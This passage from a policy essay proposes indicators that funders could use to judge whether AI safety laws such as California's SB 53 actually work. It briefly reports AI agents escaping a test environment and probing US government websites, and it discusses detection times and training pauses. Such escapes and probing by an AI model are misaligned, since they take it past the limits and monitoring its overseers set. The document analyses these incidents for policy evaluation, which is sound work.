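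OpenAI's response to the alleged escape of 20 September is more encouraging, and may be the best available sign that a developer's conduct has changed since the summer. NPR reports that after the July attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But it noticed the September escape within minutes. A funder who measured only the time to detection would still have missed that OpenAI took two hours to stop the run. The comparison also rests on only two incidents, and the evidence for the second is a plaintiff's account of the defendant's own records.

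A company can improve its average detection time without becoming safer. If it starts to log thousands of trivial events and catches each within a second, its average will look much better. The figures to follow are the times it takes to detect and to stop escapes from the test environment.

### Breaches that outsiders find

An authority controls how many breaches it finds, but it has much less control over how many outsiders find. The indicator should therefore measure the share of outsiders' findings that the authority resolved. A finding should count as resolved if it led to a correction by the company, a penalty, or a published explanation of why there was no violation.

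New York City's department would score badly on this measure because it declined to fully investigate the potential violations of Local Law 144 that state auditors found. The list for SB 53 would begin with the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. If the attorney general investigated and found nothing wrong, a one-page letter saying so would have shown other developers how he interprets the law.

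Fines are a worse measure because officials can pursue them for their own sake. Under SB 53, it is easy to prove that a company published a changed framework ten days after the 30-day deadline, but hard to prove that it failed to follow the framework in its laboratories. If the press judged an attorney general by the number of fines, he would have good reason to spend the year on late documents. He would look tougher than a colleague who spent the year persuading one developer to rebuild its test environment, although the colleague had done more good.

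Outsiders have their own incentives. A watchdog group can file 50 weak complaints and then accuse the authority of ignoring most of them. Someone neutral would have to separate the plausible complaints from the rest, which costs money and is likely to cause disputes.

Compliance checks need a list of the companies the law covers. Outsiders can draw one up for frontier AI, though they could not for New York's employers, so a funder could pay for this check every year at modest cost.

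It is harder to decide what a check should examine. A published framework shows only that a company has written one, and a simple tally would have counted xAI's first draft the same as a finished document. The best model is LEEP's repeat purchases of paint from ordinary shops in Malawi, which the manufacturers could not easily stage. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an evaluator who can examine test environments and logs at times the developer did not choose. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators it chose may provide something like this.

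### When developers change course after an incident

Changed decisions are the indicator closest to what funders want, but they are also the hardest to credit to anyone. The training pauses of 2026 illustrate this difficulty. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in late September, this time more broadly.

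A laboratory that stops training a model gives up something valuable, and no earlier pledge or statute had led to a comparable sacrifice. If an advocate had predicted in January, when SB 53 took effect, that two leading developers would suspend training within the year, the advocate would have been right, and a careless funder would have credited the law.

But the pauses followed incidents, and no authority ordered any of them. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI described its tighter controls and more isolated test environments as a response to the July attack. OpenAI linked the September pause to the escape on 20 September, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

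Legal pressure may still have contributed. By the end of September OpenAI had faced a hearing in Sacramento and formal questions from Brussels, and California had begun its investigation. Lawyers tend to advise caution at such times, and a company has a motive to describe a pause as its own good judgement. The timing cannot separate the effect of the incident from that of the legal pressure, because the incident caused the pressure and the two arrived together.

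Other evidence could help show whether a company paused because of the law or because of an incident. California's law applies to every large frontier developer, so if only the companies with recent incidents paused, the incidents are the better explanation. A regulator's written demand from before the decision would suggest that the law mattered, as would an internal memo that cites a legal duty as the reason. Wang and colleagues' suggestion that companies state whether they would have acted anyway is also worth adopting, though companies will not always answer honestly.

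A decision that is clearly attributable to a policy is not necessarily a good one. The American government's export controls certainly took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline, but outsiders cannot tell whether this made anyone safer. A changed decision doesn't guarantee a lower risk either, since the alleged escape of 20 September happened a month after OpenAI announced its first pause.

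Small repairs are easier to trace to a cause. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent immediately after CAISI's finding, and the company itself said the finding prompted the fix. A funder could collect such cases for each authority, and might learn more from ten of them than from one dramatic pause.

### After the next election

One indicator is whether a policy survives a change of government. Biden's reporting duty ended on the first day of the next administration. Labour kept the British institute, which was still publishing evaluations more than two years later.

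The American institute shows why the date of the check matters. A funder who looked in January 2026, a year after Trump took office, would have found the renamed center testing models and counted it as having survived. The administration stopped the center's reports 17 months into the term. The indicator therefore covers two years. It also covers duties and published work, not just whether the office exists, because a government can keep an office and end most of its work.

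Survival can also mislead in the opposite direction, since a law may last because it bothers nobody. Local Law 144 remained in place after a change of mayor, but the city had barely enforced it. SB 53 will be tested when Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and so will his September executive order, which his successor could presumably cancel without the legislature's approval.

### What a score of the text can tell

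All eight indicators take time, whereas the text of a law can be scored in an afternoon. One ambitious attempt at such scoring, from shortly before the release of Mythos, covered 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety frameworks of leading developers. The scorer rated each instrument on 29 kinds of risk, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement, such as audits or penalties.

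The average score across the 609 combinations was 0.64 out of 3. With the risks grouped into eight broad categories, 58% of the cells scored 0 and only 2% scored 3. Nearly all the 3s were for EU laws. Eleven kinds of risk had almost no coverage anywhere, including deceptive behaviour by models and coordination between countries in an AI emergency.

Scores like these are good at finding issues that no policy covers. If no instrument addresses an international emergency, enforcement cannot fill that gap. The scores also help keep announcements from being mistaken for progress, because a declaration full of lofty language gets only a 1.

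They are much worse at predicting what a law will do. SB 53 would probably earn this rubric's top mark for loss of control, since it has a reporting duty and a penalty of up to $1 million. California officials then found that the duty did not apply to the most serious loss of control so far. Local Law 144 would get top marks for bias in hiring. CAISI's voluntary agreements could not score above 2, but they led to two documented repairs. The scorer admits that the scale does not distinguish well-drafted provisions from poorly drafted ones, and the Hugging Face case depended on that distinction.

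The company frameworks raise a similar doubt about text scores. Anthropic's scored 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the EU AI Act, but Anthropic can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, while changing the Act takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states. The scores also come from a single person. When two researchers separately scored the White House commitments, they disagreed on about a quarter of the items, so another reader might have produced a somewhat different table. A text score is useful at the start, to filter out laws with obvious holes, but it should carry little weight once any later indicator is available.

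### Hindsight

These eight indicators come from the cases, so they naturally fit those cases. Coverage, for example, is on the list because SB 53 failed on it. A list drawn up in 2024, after the veto of SB 1047, might have focused mainly on governors. The next failure may come from something not on this list, such as a court striking down a law or a company moving its training abroad.

The samples are also small. Nearly all the evidence on coverage, disclosure and detection comes from one company over about five months, and the evidence on capacity comes from two institutes. Nobody knows the real values for the 80% and 30% in the worked example, and there may never be enough AI laws to estimate them well. The fairest test will come from laws whose results nobody has seen yet, such as New York's and Illinois's, which both take effect on 1 January 2027.

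### What a funder would do differently

A funder that took this seriously would write its predictions down when it made the grant. With eight indicators to choose from, it is easy to find a flattering one afterwards. If each appears after 30% of laws that change nothing, and they appear independently, then at least one will appear after 94% of such laws. A prediction made in advance removes most of that freedom, provided that it has a date, a probability and a source that will settle it. For the laws now starting, it might include:

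- By 1 July 2027, New York's new office will have a working channel for incident reports and at least five technical staff.
- California's first annual report on critical safety incidents will count fewer incidents than developers have themselves made public for the same period.
- By the end of 2027, California will have enacted a duty to report an escape that injures nobody.

The second of these is a prediction of failure, and a funder should make some predictions of failure about laws it likes. It should also decide beforehand how each result would change its view. Someone other than the grantmaker should judge the outcome, since Prieto found that the same person usually filled both roles.

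Another indicator is whether funding continues after a law is signed. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025 and its final version takes effect in January 2027, so a one-year grant that began with the vote would have run out six months before developers had any duties under the law. Funders could pay people to comment on draft rules, check the covered companies each year, test definitions against new incidents and help employees use the whistleblower channels.

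Funding follow-up work can be worthwhile even if it improves each step only slightly. If each of the six steps after enactment has the invented 80% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 26%. Raising each step to 85% would raise the total to about 38%. To gain as much by lobbying alone, a funder would have to raise a bill's chance of passage from the typical 12% to about 17%. Which is cheaper will vary, and passing a bill may be the better buy when a legislature is unusually willing, but a funder who spends nothing on the later steps is assuming that lobbying is always the better buy.

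Funders should check the indicators at fixed intervals, such as six, 12 and 24 months after the law starts to apply. If they counted from enactment, they would examine Illinois's audit requirement a year before any auditor starts work. They should keep to these dates even when the news is good or the grantee has moved on to another bill, because people otherwise tend to check when there is something to celebrate. They should also be slow to blame an advocacy group for a missed indicator, since a group that wrote a sound bill does not control a later governor's budget. Grantees who expect to be punished for bad results will propose indicators that are sure to look good.

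This would slow grantmakers down a little, and Coefficient Giving, for one, values its speed. But it need not delay the grant, because a funder can approve the money in 12 days and spend an hour on the predictions in the same two weeks. The checks come later, and an outside evaluator could do them.

Publishing the results would matter because legislators copy one another. New York adopted California's narrow definition of an incident in March 2026, less than three months after SB 53 took effect and four months before the Hugging Face breach exposed what the definition left out. Illinois then followed both states. A coverage test published in 2025 would have cost almost nothing, and all three legislatures could have read it.
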